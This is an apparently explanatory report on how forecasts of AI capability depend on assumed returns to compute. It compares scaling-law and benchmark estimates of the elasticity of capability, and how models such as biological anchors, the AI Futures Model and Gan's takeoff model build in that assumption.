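# Assumed returns to compute in forecasts of AI capability

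## What are returns to compute, and why does a forecast need them?

Compute is the computing work that developers use to train, run and study AI systems. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The compute behind leading AI models has grown several-fold a year for more than a decade. The models have become far more capable over the same period, and many forecasters use the growth in compute to project future capability. To do that, they must make an assumption about the returns to compute, which is economists' term for how much an output rises when compute rises and the other inputs stay fixed. The output may be a model's capability or the pace of research.

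### What developers do with compute

Training compute is used for the runs that produce a released model. Experimental compute is used for trial runs that test ideas and do not produce a released model. Inference compute is used to run a trained model, whether for customers or for the developer's own research. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. About a tenth of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on experiments and related work, such as generating synthetic data.

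Like OpenAI, two smaller Chinese companies spent only a minority of their research and development compute budgets on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, based on accounts the companies disclosed when they listed in Hong Kong. These are shares of money, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the experimental share of actual FLOP is probably somewhat lower. At OpenAI, inference has since caught up with research and development, and the two split the company's compute roughly evenly in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

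Compute for one use can fall while compute for another rises, so a forecaster has to say which use they mean. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Yet OpenAI's projected spending on all research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Someone who plotted capability against training compute alone would see a better model trained with less compute and would miss the extra experiments.

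Better methods also raise capability. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so it doubles when the same result takes half the compute. The training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Forecasters often multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute. A developer who uses ten times the compute, with methods three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute. The multiplication is valid only if a better method helps by the same factor at every model size, and the same paper cites evidence against that.

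### Elasticity, power laws and logarithms

The usual measure of returns is the elasticity, the percentage change in an output that a one-percent change in one input causes, with the other inputs fixed. For an output Y and an input X,

ε = d log Y / d log X.

The elasticity of output with respect to compute is the slope of the curve when output is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes. With an elasticity of 0.5, 1% more compute brings about 0.5% more output, and ten times the compute brings about 3.2 times the output (10^0.5).

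Forecasters mostly choose between two curves. Under a power law, Y = kC^a, where Y is output and C is compute, the elasticity equals the exponent a at every level of compute, and each tenfold increase multiplies output by the same factor. Under logarithmic returns, Y = a + b log₁₀ C, each tenfold increase adds the same amount to output, and the elasticity is b/(Y ln 10), which shrinks as Y grows.

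A power law and a logarithmic curve can look alike over a short range. If an output starts at 1 and reaches 3.2 after the first tenfold increase in compute, then after three tenfold increases it would be about 32 under a power law and about 7.5 under a logarithmic curve.

### Four scales for capability

All of this presupposes a number for capability, and researchers have several.

The oldest measure in this literature is loss, a model's average error in predicting text. Loss tends to fall as a power law in training compute, with a small exponent. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would cut the loss by 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. A power law plotted on two logarithmic axes is a straight line, and Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, warns that such graphs give the misleading impression that error falls steadily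 with no diminishing returns.

Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions or tasks that a model gets right. It cannot pass 100%, so gains must shrink near the top whatever happens to the underlying skill. In an early example for computer programming from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate from about 65% to about 75%. CSET projected about 80% for $1 billion and 90% for $1 trillion, and described the returns as sharply diminishing. That is true of accuracy, but the failure rate falls by 29% with the first tenfold increase in budget, 20% with the second, and about 21% with each of the three after that. From the second increase on, this is close to a constant proportional return.

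The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reports that the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

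The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which they first fitted to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve,

score = σ(s(m − d)),

where m is the model's capability, d the benchmark's difficulty, s the steepness of the curve and σ the function that turns the result into a share between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the fit puts all the models on one scale, even those that never took the same test. The zero and the unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch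 AI launched the index, a gain of five points went with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

### Diminishing on which scale?

Because of that last correspondence, the same set of models can show two kinds of returns. Suppose the index rises ten points with each tenfold increase in training compute, and every five-point rise comes with a doubling of time horizon.

| Training compute (relative) | Index | Time horizon |
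|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 1 hour |
| 10 | 140 | 4 hours |
| 100 | 150 | 16 hours |
| 1,000 | 160 | 64 hours |

On the index, returns to compute are logarithmic, so each added point takes more compute than the one before. On time horizon, which is an exponential of the index, returns follow a power law with a constant elasticity of about 0.6, but the gain per added unit of compute still shrinks, from 20 minutes over the first step to about 3 minutes over the last. A claim of "diminishing returns" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the scale and whether it compares equal additions of compute or equal multiples.

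The elasticity of ECI itself means little because it depends on Epoch AI's arbitrary choice of zero. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by defining capability as the exponential of ECI. Moving the zero then multiplies capability by a constant, which does not change the elasticity. Changing the size of the unit still does, so their figure of about 6.5 for the elasticity of capability to training compute cannot be compared with an elasticity of time horizon.

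Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that a question about returns to scale needs a measure on which one more unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. The equal steps of ECI come from the assumed S-curve, and other curves fit the benchmark data about as well. Time horizon has a real unit, but taking it at face value leads to odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes, so that single update was a larger advance in minutes than all earlier progress up to Opus 4.5.

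Lewis's argument counts against statements such as "AI is twice as capable as last year". It is a weaker objection to forecasts of a stated quantity. If a forecaster predicts that models will reach an ECI of 170, or a time horizon of one month, in a certain year, converting the prediction to another scale does not change the date, provided the relation between the two scales continues to hold. However, the forecaster cannot tell from the predicted value alone how much the milestone will matter.

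Some disputes about diminishing returns come from a different ambiguity. The essayist Gwern, in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* (2024), reserves the phrase for results worse than the known power laws predict. In a comment at Econlib that November, Gwern added that AI researchers had measured the shrinking gains long ago and were using the power laws to design and forecast their models. In this usage, a model that costs ten times as much and improves only slightly does not show diminishing returns if the power laws predicted that improvement. A forecast that already includes the power law needs no correction for diminishing returns in the ordinary sense, but it does need correcting if the power law breaks.

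### Why a trend over time does not reveal returns

A forecaster needs a theory of returns to compute because the slope of capability against compute over the past several years also reflects growth in other inputs. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that staff numbers at leading developers have recently grown two- to threefold a year. Most of the estimates they collect for recent growth in algorithmic efficiency are between threefold and tenfold a year.

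Whitfill and colleagues write the relation in a form that makes the problem plain. If time horizon depends only on effective compute, then

growth of time horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency),

with each growth rate taken as the yearly change in the logarithm. A doubling every seven months is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. Let training compute grow 4.5-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold and the elasticity must be about 0.46. If efficiency grows tenfold, effective compute grows 45-fold and the elasticity must be about 0.31. Both pairs of numbers reproduce the historical line exactly.

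The two pairs of numbers give different forecasts once the inputs stop growing together. If training compute levelled off while methods kept improving at their old rate, time horizon would grow about 1.7-fold a year under the first pair and about 2.1-fold under the second. If better methods come only from experiments that need ever more compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, then a halt in all compute growth would eventually halt progress altogether. The past trend is consistent with all three assumptions.

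Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, treat compute and researchers as joint inputs to AI research, Y = AK^α L^(1−α), where K is the stock of computing capacity, L the number of researchers and A a productivity term. They inferred α, the elasticity to compute, from the share of research organisations' output that goes on payroll rather than estimating it from the trend, and got a value of about 0.2. This explains why AI papers and patents doubled only about every ten years while computing resources doubled about every two.

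Machine-learning benchmarks, however, improved much faster than papers and patents, doubling every two and a half to three years on the authors' index. Part of their explanation is that AI's share of all computing grew, so their series understates the input. As evidence, they cite the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia, which rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. This is plausible, but a higher elasticity would also explain the faster improvement, and the trend alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

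To separate the inputs, researchers need cases in which only compute changes. Whitfill and colleagues compare models of different sizes within a single family, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, whose members share nearly the same training methods. Researchers can also train the same design at several sizes as an experiment. Neither method is available for every kind of compute, least of all for the experimental compute inside private companies.

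### The three assumptions in a forecast

Forecasters who work from compute must first assume how fast it will grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Sustaining such growth depends on money, power and chips as much as on technique. Epoch AI has noted that it may require the whole industry to build computing capacity faster, with capital spending on AI already approaching $1 trillion a year.

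A forecast then needs an assumption about the size of the return, for a specified use of compute and on a specified scale. Forecasters who extrapolate capability directly over time make this assumption implicitly, because they suppose that whatever mix of inputs drove the past trend will keep growing in the same way.

The remaining assumption is that the return stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues show that the elasticity of time horizon to training compute is constant if and only if time horizon is a power law in effective compute. They think a power law is reasonable but say that data from 2019 to 2025 cannot guarantee it will hold in later years. Even a modest drift in the elasticity can change a forecast. In the table above, time horizon rises 64-fold over three tenfold increases in compute. If the elasticity were 0.6 for the first increase, 0.45 for the second and 0.3 for the third,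 time horizon would rise 22-fold.

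## Where do the main forecasts put the assumption?

Some forecasters extrapolate a measure of capability over time without mentioning compute. Others name the amount of effective compute at which they expect a given capability. The most detailed forecasts model AI research itself, with parameters for how much faster it goes when researchers have more compute. All of these forecasts assume some return to compute, but readers can find and change the number only if the forecaster states it.

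### Extending a trend over time

METR's researchers fit a straight line to the logarithm of models' time horizons against release date, which gives an exponential with a doubling time of about seven months. A working month of 167 hours is about 14 times the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, or 3.8 doublings, so the trend reaches a horizon of that length about 27 months after that model's release.

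A forecast from the ECI trend works the same way, except that the line is straight in index points. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130 points) in June 2024, and OpenAI released GPT-5 (150 points) in August 2025. A line through those two models alone rises about 18 points a year.

Neither calculation has a term for compute, so the forecaster has to assume that input growth and returns will both continue as they have. The only evidence for this is that the trend line has been fairly straight so far. That is a reasonable basis for a forecast only while inputs keep growing as before. Whitfill and colleagues avoid the problem by tying time horizon to effective compute.

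Sevilla and Edelman, two Epoch AI researchers, discussed a change of this kind in a 2025 podcast. They put the growth of training compute at about fivefold a year and expected it to fall to between 2.5-fold and threefold. Part of the past growth came from longer training runs, and developers have little reason to train for longer than three to six months. On a logarithmic scale, the slowdown would cut the growth rate by 32% to 43%. Extending the time-horizon trend line involves no input for compute growth, so that method can't account for this slowdown.

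They still expected a training run of 10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade, about a thousand times the size of runs at the time, which would require compute to grow a little under fourfold a year. To judge how capable the resulting model would be, they compared the run with the roughly 10,000-fold difference in compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4. They predicted fairly competent agents and some new results in mathematics and physics. They state the amount of compute but estimate the return to it by analogy, without giving a curve or number.

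### Compute thresholds

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, published the best-known threshold forecast in 2020. Cotra estimated how much training compute developers would need, using 2020 methods, to produce AI that transforms the economy. Nobody could measure that quantity, so Cotra based the estimate on comparisons with computation in nature, and the forecast became known as "biological anchors". The anchors ranged from the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, about 10^24 FLOP, to all the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. Those in between combined brain size with evidence from machine learning on how much training larger networks need.

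Cotra weighted the anchors by judgement and converted expected algorithmic progress into equivalent training compute. She then compared the compute requirement with likely spending and chip prices, and got a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved the median to about 2040.

For any single requirement, the assumed return is a step, with the capability absent below a threshold and present above it. The threshold's location is uncertain, and how much that affects the forecast date depends on how quickly effective compute grows. At 13.5-fold a year, the lower of the two rates worked out earlier, a threshold ten times higher delays the forecast by about 11 months, and crossing the whole range from 10^24 to 10^41 would take 15 years. Cotra expected much slower growth, so the same disagreement about the threshold changed the forecast date by many decades.

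Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy at the time, replaced the step with a ramp in a "compute-centric" model published in 2023. Each cognitive task has its own threshold, and the most important parameter is how many times more effective compute it takes to automate all tasks than to automate a fifth of them. Davidson's central guess was 10,000, judged from indirect evidence because nobody had observed such a ramp. With effective compute growing 13.5-fold a year, an increase of that size would take about three and a half years.

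Davidson expected faster algorithmic progress, because AI would come to do part of the research. The model divides software and hardware research into many tasks. The research input depends on the share of tasks AI can do, the compute available to run the AI, and the compute available for experiments. The model then converts this input into algorithmic efficiency, with each further improvement taking more research than the last. Davidson used Cotra's method to estimate the training requirement, as Epoch AI later did in its GATE model.

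Davidson's model also includes diminishing returns through a penalty for duplicated effort. The model raises the research done in each period to a power, 0.7 by default, before adding it to the cumulative total. Doubling the input then yields about 1.6 times as much progress. On Davidson's best-guess settings, full automation arrives in 2040. Lowering the exponent to 0.1, so that doubling the input yields only 7% more progress, moves the date to 2045. On more aggressive settings, where full automation arrives in 2027, the same change delays it by two years.

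These are small shifts for such a large change in the exponent, probably because rising spending on training keeps adding effective compute even when research yields little. They also don't isolate the effect of the return to compute, since the exponent applies to compute and labour together. It is debatable whether the penalty should apply to AI assistance, because a tool that makes each researcher twice as fast does not add researchers who might duplicate one another's work.

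Both forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. Forecasters no longer have to rely on the brain to locate the threshold, because they can extrapolate measured performance on software tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, has made this change while keeping much of Davidson's approach to research.

### Models of the research process

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research. In its compute forecast, Romeo Dean projects that the world's stock of AI-relevant compute will grow 2.25-fold a year, or about tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. He derived this from expected chip production and chip improvements.

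That forecast covers supply and contains no assumption about returns. The assumption is in a companion forecast, where the authors estimated how many times faster algorithmic progress would be once AI reached certain milestones. They chose a multiplier of five for an AI better than the best human coders, allowing for the fact that coding labour would be abundant but experiments would still need compute. The multiplier combines the returns to labour and to compute, so a reader cannot vary them separately.

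The successor, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), has separate terms for the two. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding, and the forecasters locate it by extrapolating METR's time horizon against effective compute. Before that point, AI automates coding task by task:

- Each task has a threshold of effective compute. Once models pass it, AI can do the task, and the amount of work done per unit of compute then rises as a power law in effective compute.
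- Human coders and the compute for running AI go to whichever tasks need them most. The model adds up the work with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, a formula with one parameter, ρ, for how easily one kind of work can replace another. The default is ρ = −2, which means not very easily.
- The model raises total coding labour to the power λ, about 0.5 by default, because coders working in parallel achieve less than one coder working faster. Four times the labour counts as twice the speed.
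- A second function of the same type combines this labour with experimental compute to give the rate at which experiments get done.

A simplified case shows how strongly these settings limit the gains from automation. Suppose coding consists of two equally important tasks, with half the coders on each, and AI takes over all of one task at negligible cost. All the coders then move to the other task, doubling the work done there. With ρ = −2, total coding labour rises about 2.8-fold. Raising that to the power of 0.5 reduces the gain to 1.7-fold, and the rate of experiments rises by less because experimental compute has not changed.

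Compute enters this model in three ways, each with its own return. More training compute lets AI do more tasks, more inference compute lets developers run more AI, and more experimental compute relieves the remaining shortage. Users can change the settings in a web version of the model.

The AI Futures Project reports that its new model predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than its *AI 2027* models did. The project attributes a significant part of the difference to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. This gives some indication of how much the dates depend on assumed returns, although the forecasters also changed other things.

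The forecasters have since revised their forecasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, their median estimates for the time from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses top experts in every domain ranged from 9 to 18 months. Their 90th percentiles ranged from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so they leave considerable room for a much slower takeoff.

### An elasticity of one half

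Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the same period with a single parameter for the return to compute. Gan set out the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) and used it again in two papers of November 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock* and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Capability F runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at AI that surpasses top experts, and it rises at the rate

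dF/dt = φ(F) (xK)^ε.

Here K is the developer's total compute, x is the share used for capability research, and φ(F) is the research productivity of models with capability F. The exponent ε is the research elasticity, the percentage by which the pace of research rises when research compute rises by 1%. Gan sets it at 1/2 and assumes total compute doubles every six months. Research compute in this model includes both experiments and training stronger models, so ε is the return to the two combined.

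After three years, compute has doubled six times and is up 64-fold. If the research share stays fixed, the pace of research at a given capability is up 8-fold, the square root of 64. With an elasticity of 1, it would be up 64-fold, and with an elasticity of 1/4, only 2.8-fold.

These figures cover only the contribution of compute. Gan also assumes that better models make research ten times as productive for the same compute by the end of the takeoff as at the start. In the baseline scenario the takeoff lasts 18 months, during which compute grows eightfold and makes research 2.8 times as fast. Combined with the tenfold gain from better models, this gives the 28-fold acceleration Gan reports. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for less than a third of that acceleration.

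Gan offers little support for the value of 1/2. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* lists it among the "illustrative parameters", and the two November papers mark it as assumed. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not estimates of any developer's capabilities. Because all the papers use the same model by the same author, their agreement on 1/2 adds no evidence for it.

There is more evidence for the growth rate of compute. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan points out that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times the $1.39 billion it spent a year earlier, which amounts to a doubling every six months. Gan treats this as a fast case because Anthropic was among the fastest-growing developers and spending is not the same as physical compute.

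### How much depends on the elasticity?

Gan tests how the elasticity affects a policy choice between taking extra compute for safety research from customers and taking it from capability research. Taking it from capability research delays better models by an amount that depends on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 1/2, moving one percentage point of total compute out of capability research delays the end of the takeoff by 0.11 months. With an elasticity of 0.3, the delay is 0.08 months.

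In the baseline, whether capability research or customers are the better source of compute depends on how much of the compute freed by research at the end of the takeoff can go to customers. If the elasticity is below 0.31, research is the better source in every case, because slowing it causes so little delay. Above 0.85, customers are the better source even if they could not use any of the freed compute. The recommendation can therefore reverse within a range of elasticities that Gan considers compatible with the evidence.

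Some of Gan's other conclusions seem less sensitive to this assumption. In the baseline of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three competing developers face a 75% probability of catastrophe, compared with about 6% under a common limit on research. Removing the competition for commercial leadership closes 91% of that gap, or 89% if compute doubles every 20 months instead of every six. The slower doubling reduces the growth of research capacity as much as an elasticity of 0.15 would, but it does not alter the response to a change in the research share.

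These tests cannot show how the elasticity affects a forecast date. Whenever Gan changes a parameter such as the elasticity, the overall speed of research is refitted so that an unrestricted takeoff still lasts 18 months, a figure based on the AI Futures Project's judgement.

The equation allows such a test if one holds the starting pace of research fixed instead. The middle column below gives the result. The last column keeps the 18-month takeoff and shows how much later it would end if the developer halved the research share throughout.

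| Research elasticity | Rise in research pace from three years of compute growth | Length of takeoff, same starting pace | Delay from halving research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64-fold | 13.3 months | 5.4 months |
| 1/2 (Gan's value) | 8-fold | 18 months | 4.1 months |
| 1/4 | 2.8-fold | 22.5 months | 2.6 months |
| 0 | none | 31.7 months | none |

The takeoff requires as much research as the developer could do in 31.7 months if its compute stayed at the starting level while its models improved. Growth in compute shortens this to 18 months at an elasticity of 1/2. Raising the elasticity from 1/4 to 1 ends the takeoff only about nine months sooner, because the takeoff is over before most of the 23-fold difference in pace after three years has built up. The elasticity matters more over longer periods. Gan also runs a slower scenario with a 36-month takeoff. With the starting pace of that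 scenario held fixed, the takeoff would last 23 months at an elasticity of 1 and 52 months at 1/4.

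## How much capability does more training compute buy?

Gan's research elasticity covers experiments and training together, and its value is an assumption. There is more evidence about the effect of training compute alone, because researchers can train one design at several sizes and compare the results. Cunningham and colleagues treat the response of capability to training compute as the best-measured quantity in their model, but the two estimates forecasters are most likely to use differ by a factor of about two.

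### Scaling laws for loss

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. In 2020, a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan reported that loss, a measure of prediction error, falls as a power law in training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05.

Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that separates the size of the model from the amount of data:

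L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of training tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too small a model and too little data.

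Training takes roughly 6ND FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade parameters against tokens. With the best split, the part of the loss above the floor falls as a power law in compute with an exponent of αβ/(α + β), or about 0.15. Ten times the compute then removes about 30% of the loss above the floor, but much less of the total:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
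|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| 10^24 | 0.22 | 1.91 |
| 10^25 | 0.16 | 1.85 |
| 10^26 | 0.11 | 1.80 |

Kaplan's team had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann's team found that parameters and data should grow in roughly equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and far more data, and it beat Gopher on most benchmarks. The return to compute therefore depends partly on how well developers divide compute between model size and data, which makes the return harder to measure.

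### From loss to capability

These formulas predict loss well, but a forecaster wants to know what a model can do. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP lowers the total loss by about 0.066, or about 3%. Because loss is an average per token, the differences compound over a longer text, and the improved model would assign a typical 1,000-token document more than 10^28 times the probability it did before. Neither the percentage nor the probability ratio measures how many more tasks the model can complete.

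In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 OpenAI post, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that loss is the best single measure of progress in pretraining, but concedes that it does not correspond directly to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for a given body of text. As models approach it, Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly while each small improvement brings a larger gain in intelligence. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, makes models drastically more capable without lowering their pretraining loss.

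Researchers can still relate loss to capability after the fact. OpenAI's models became capable of fluent conversation at one level of loss and of useful chain-of-thought reasoning at a lower one. But Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that those abilities would appear at those levels. A forecaster who relied on a scaling law in 2020 could have predicted the loss of a much larger model quite well and still had little idea what the model could do.

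### One recipe at several sizes

Whitfill and colleagues relate compute directly to time horizon, without using loss as an intermediate step. If time horizon is a power law in effective compute, then plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for any fixed set of algorithms. The slope should be the same for every set, since better algorithms only shift the line upwards.

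Whitfill and colleagues tested this within two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred Qwen's time horizons from scores on ordinary benchmarks. They ran METR's own tasks on Llama, though less carefully than METR usually does, and advise giving those measurements less weight.

This produced 30 data points. The fit gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, but used the same slope for all. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the starting levels left unexplained (R² = 0.906). The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the points level off somewhat at the top.

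One possible reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text. Whitfill and colleagues therefore used Hoffmann's formula to work out each model's loss, then calculated the least compute that could have reached that loss with the best split between parameters and data.

Approximate numbers for Llama 3.1 show the effect. Assuming 15 trillion training tokens for each model, a better split of compute between parameters and data could have matched the 8-billion-parameter model with about half of its compute, and the 405-billion-parameter model with about 88%. The 70-billion-parameter model was already close to the best split. The adjustment therefore moves the smallest and largest models to the left on the plot, which makes the slope shallower at the bottom and steeper at the top.

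With this adjustment the R² rose to 0.949. The estimated elasticity of time horizon to training compute is about 0.454, so ten times the compute gives a time horizon 2.8 times as long. Whitfill and colleagues use the constant elasticity to forecast what would happen if compute growth slowed.

However, some of the levelling off remains. When Whitfill and colleagues let the elasticity change with compute, the R² rose again, to 0.972, and the elasticity declined as compute grew. Adding a parameter never worsens the fit, but this single addition cut the unexplained variation from 5.1% to 2.8%, a considerable improvement. They regard this as weak evidence of a declining return, and they do not consider the test as a whole decisive because it includes only two families.

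Forecasters are also now interested in time horizons of days or months, which are far longer than that of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

### A steeper slope across all models

The other estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues report that the index rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute (one natural-log unit). The figure comes from a regression of the index on the logarithm of compute across the models in Epoch AI's data.

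Ten times the compute is 2.3 natural-log units, so it would add about 15 points. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that time horizon doubles with every five points, so 15 points would mean three doublings, or a time horizon eight times as long. The implied elasticity of time horizon with respect to compute is 0.9, about twice the estimate from Llama and Qwen.

The rule of thumb looks sound as a description of how models have improved over time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating their capability scores to the logarithm of METR's time horizons, with an R² of 0.85. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on their scale and 20 points apart on the published index, so one unit is worth about 24 points. With that conversion, their line implies that time horizon doubles with every 4.5 points on the index.

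The growth rates of the index and time horizon also match. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At five points per doubling, time horizon would double every 4.3 months, and METR's data suggest about four months from 2024. An error in the conversion is therefore unlikely to explain a twofold gap, and using 4.5 points instead of five would slightly widen the gap.

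### Does the steeper slope include better algorithms?

A more likely explanation is that the regression's estimate of the effect of compute includes some of the gains from better methods, since newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Cunningham and colleagues mention no adjustment for release date.

Ho and colleagues tried to separate the two by measuring the slope only among models that share a training recipe. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta and each with four models. The table converts their results to points on the index, and then to time horizon by each of the two rules.

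| Models compared | Index points from 10× compute | Time horizon, at 5 points per doubling | Time horizon, by Ho and colleagues' line |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15 | 8-fold | 10-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 11 | 4.6-fold | 5.5-fold |
| LLaMA | 10 | 3.9-fold | 4.6-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 7 | 2.5-fold | 2.8-fold |

All three families have a shallower slope than the full set of models. On average they gain about 4 points per natural-log unit of compute, compared with 6.5 across all models.

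This is roughly the difference one would expect if the estimated slope for compute also included the effect of algorithmic progress. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If compute rose exactly in line with release date, each natural-log unit of compute would come with 0.73 natural-log units of efficiency. A true slope of 3.8 would then look like a slope of 6.5.

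The overall pace of progress supports the same conclusion. Ho and colleagues find that the best models have improved by 0.55 units a year on their scale, or about 13 index points. With a slope of 6.5, growth in training compute alone would account for almost 10 of those points. The remainder would imply that algorithmic efficiency grows only about 1.7-fold a year, which is less than most direct estimates.

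Other factors may bias the regression in the opposite direction. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones (distillation), and these small models score higher than their own training compute would suggest. Ho and colleagues excluded them when estimating algorithmic progress. The relation between the index and time horizon may also differ within a model family. Developers have increasingly trained models for long software tasks, which would lengthen time horizons without any change in model size.

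The LLaMA 3.1 result in the table closely matches Whitfill and colleagues' 2.8-fold, but their sample includes the same family, so the match is not independent confirmation. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of their LLaMA 3.1 result because it is much lower than those for the two older families and they could not find out why, but they had no strong reason to drop it. Without it, their line would put the best available estimate of the elasticity of time horizon at about 0.7.

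The same uncertainty affects estimates of algorithmic progress, because researchers attribute to better methods whatever gains compute does not explain. Ho and colleagues find that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 4-fold a year using the slope from LLaMA 2, and 20-fold using the slope from LLaMA 3.1. Whitfill and colleagues' slope implies a 3.5-fold fall each year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

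An elasticity of time horizon between about 0.45 and 0.75 seems reasonable for forecasting what more compute would do with the same methods. The slope of 6.5 index points is better suited to extending a trend in which methods improve alongside compute. Applying that slope to effective compute would count part of the algorithmic progress twice. Some algorithmic gains may also depend on scale, in which case the contributions of compute and algorithms cannot be fully separated.

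### Are these returns poor?

Toby Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox* that the returns to compute are extremely poor. He starts with a chart that OpenAI published with its reasoning model o1, in which accuracy on a mathematics competition rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Steady gains therefore require exponentially more compute, which computer scientists usually take as a sign that a problem is intractable or that the method amounts to brute force.

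Ord finds the same pattern in pretraining. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In most fields, people would expect a 70-fold increase in resources to produce more than a perceptible improvement. Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss. With the 2020 exponent of 0.05, accuracy grows as the 20th root of compute, so doubling accuracy takes about a million times the compute.

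That last figure depends heavily on the choice of scale. The reciprocal of total loss can never rise above a fixed ceiling, because part of the loss is unpredictability in the text that no model could remove. Halving the part of the loss above Hoffmann's floor takes about 90 times the compute. At an elasticity of 0.454, a 70-fold increase in compute makes the time horizon about seven times as long. Returns still diminish on both of these measures, but much less severely than the 20th root suggests.

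Another reply is that developers already knew this. The power laws implied these costs from the start, as Gwern points out, and developers scaled up because they expected the results to be worth it. Ord largely accepts this. In 2020 developers had used so little compute that they could increase it thousands of times over and still stay within a large company's budget.

Compute also gets cheaper, and better algorithms reduce how much of it a given capability requires. Ord argues that algorithmic progress only changes the constant in front of the curve. A year of better algorithms divides every compute requirement by about three, but if raising quality took exponentially more compute before, it still does.

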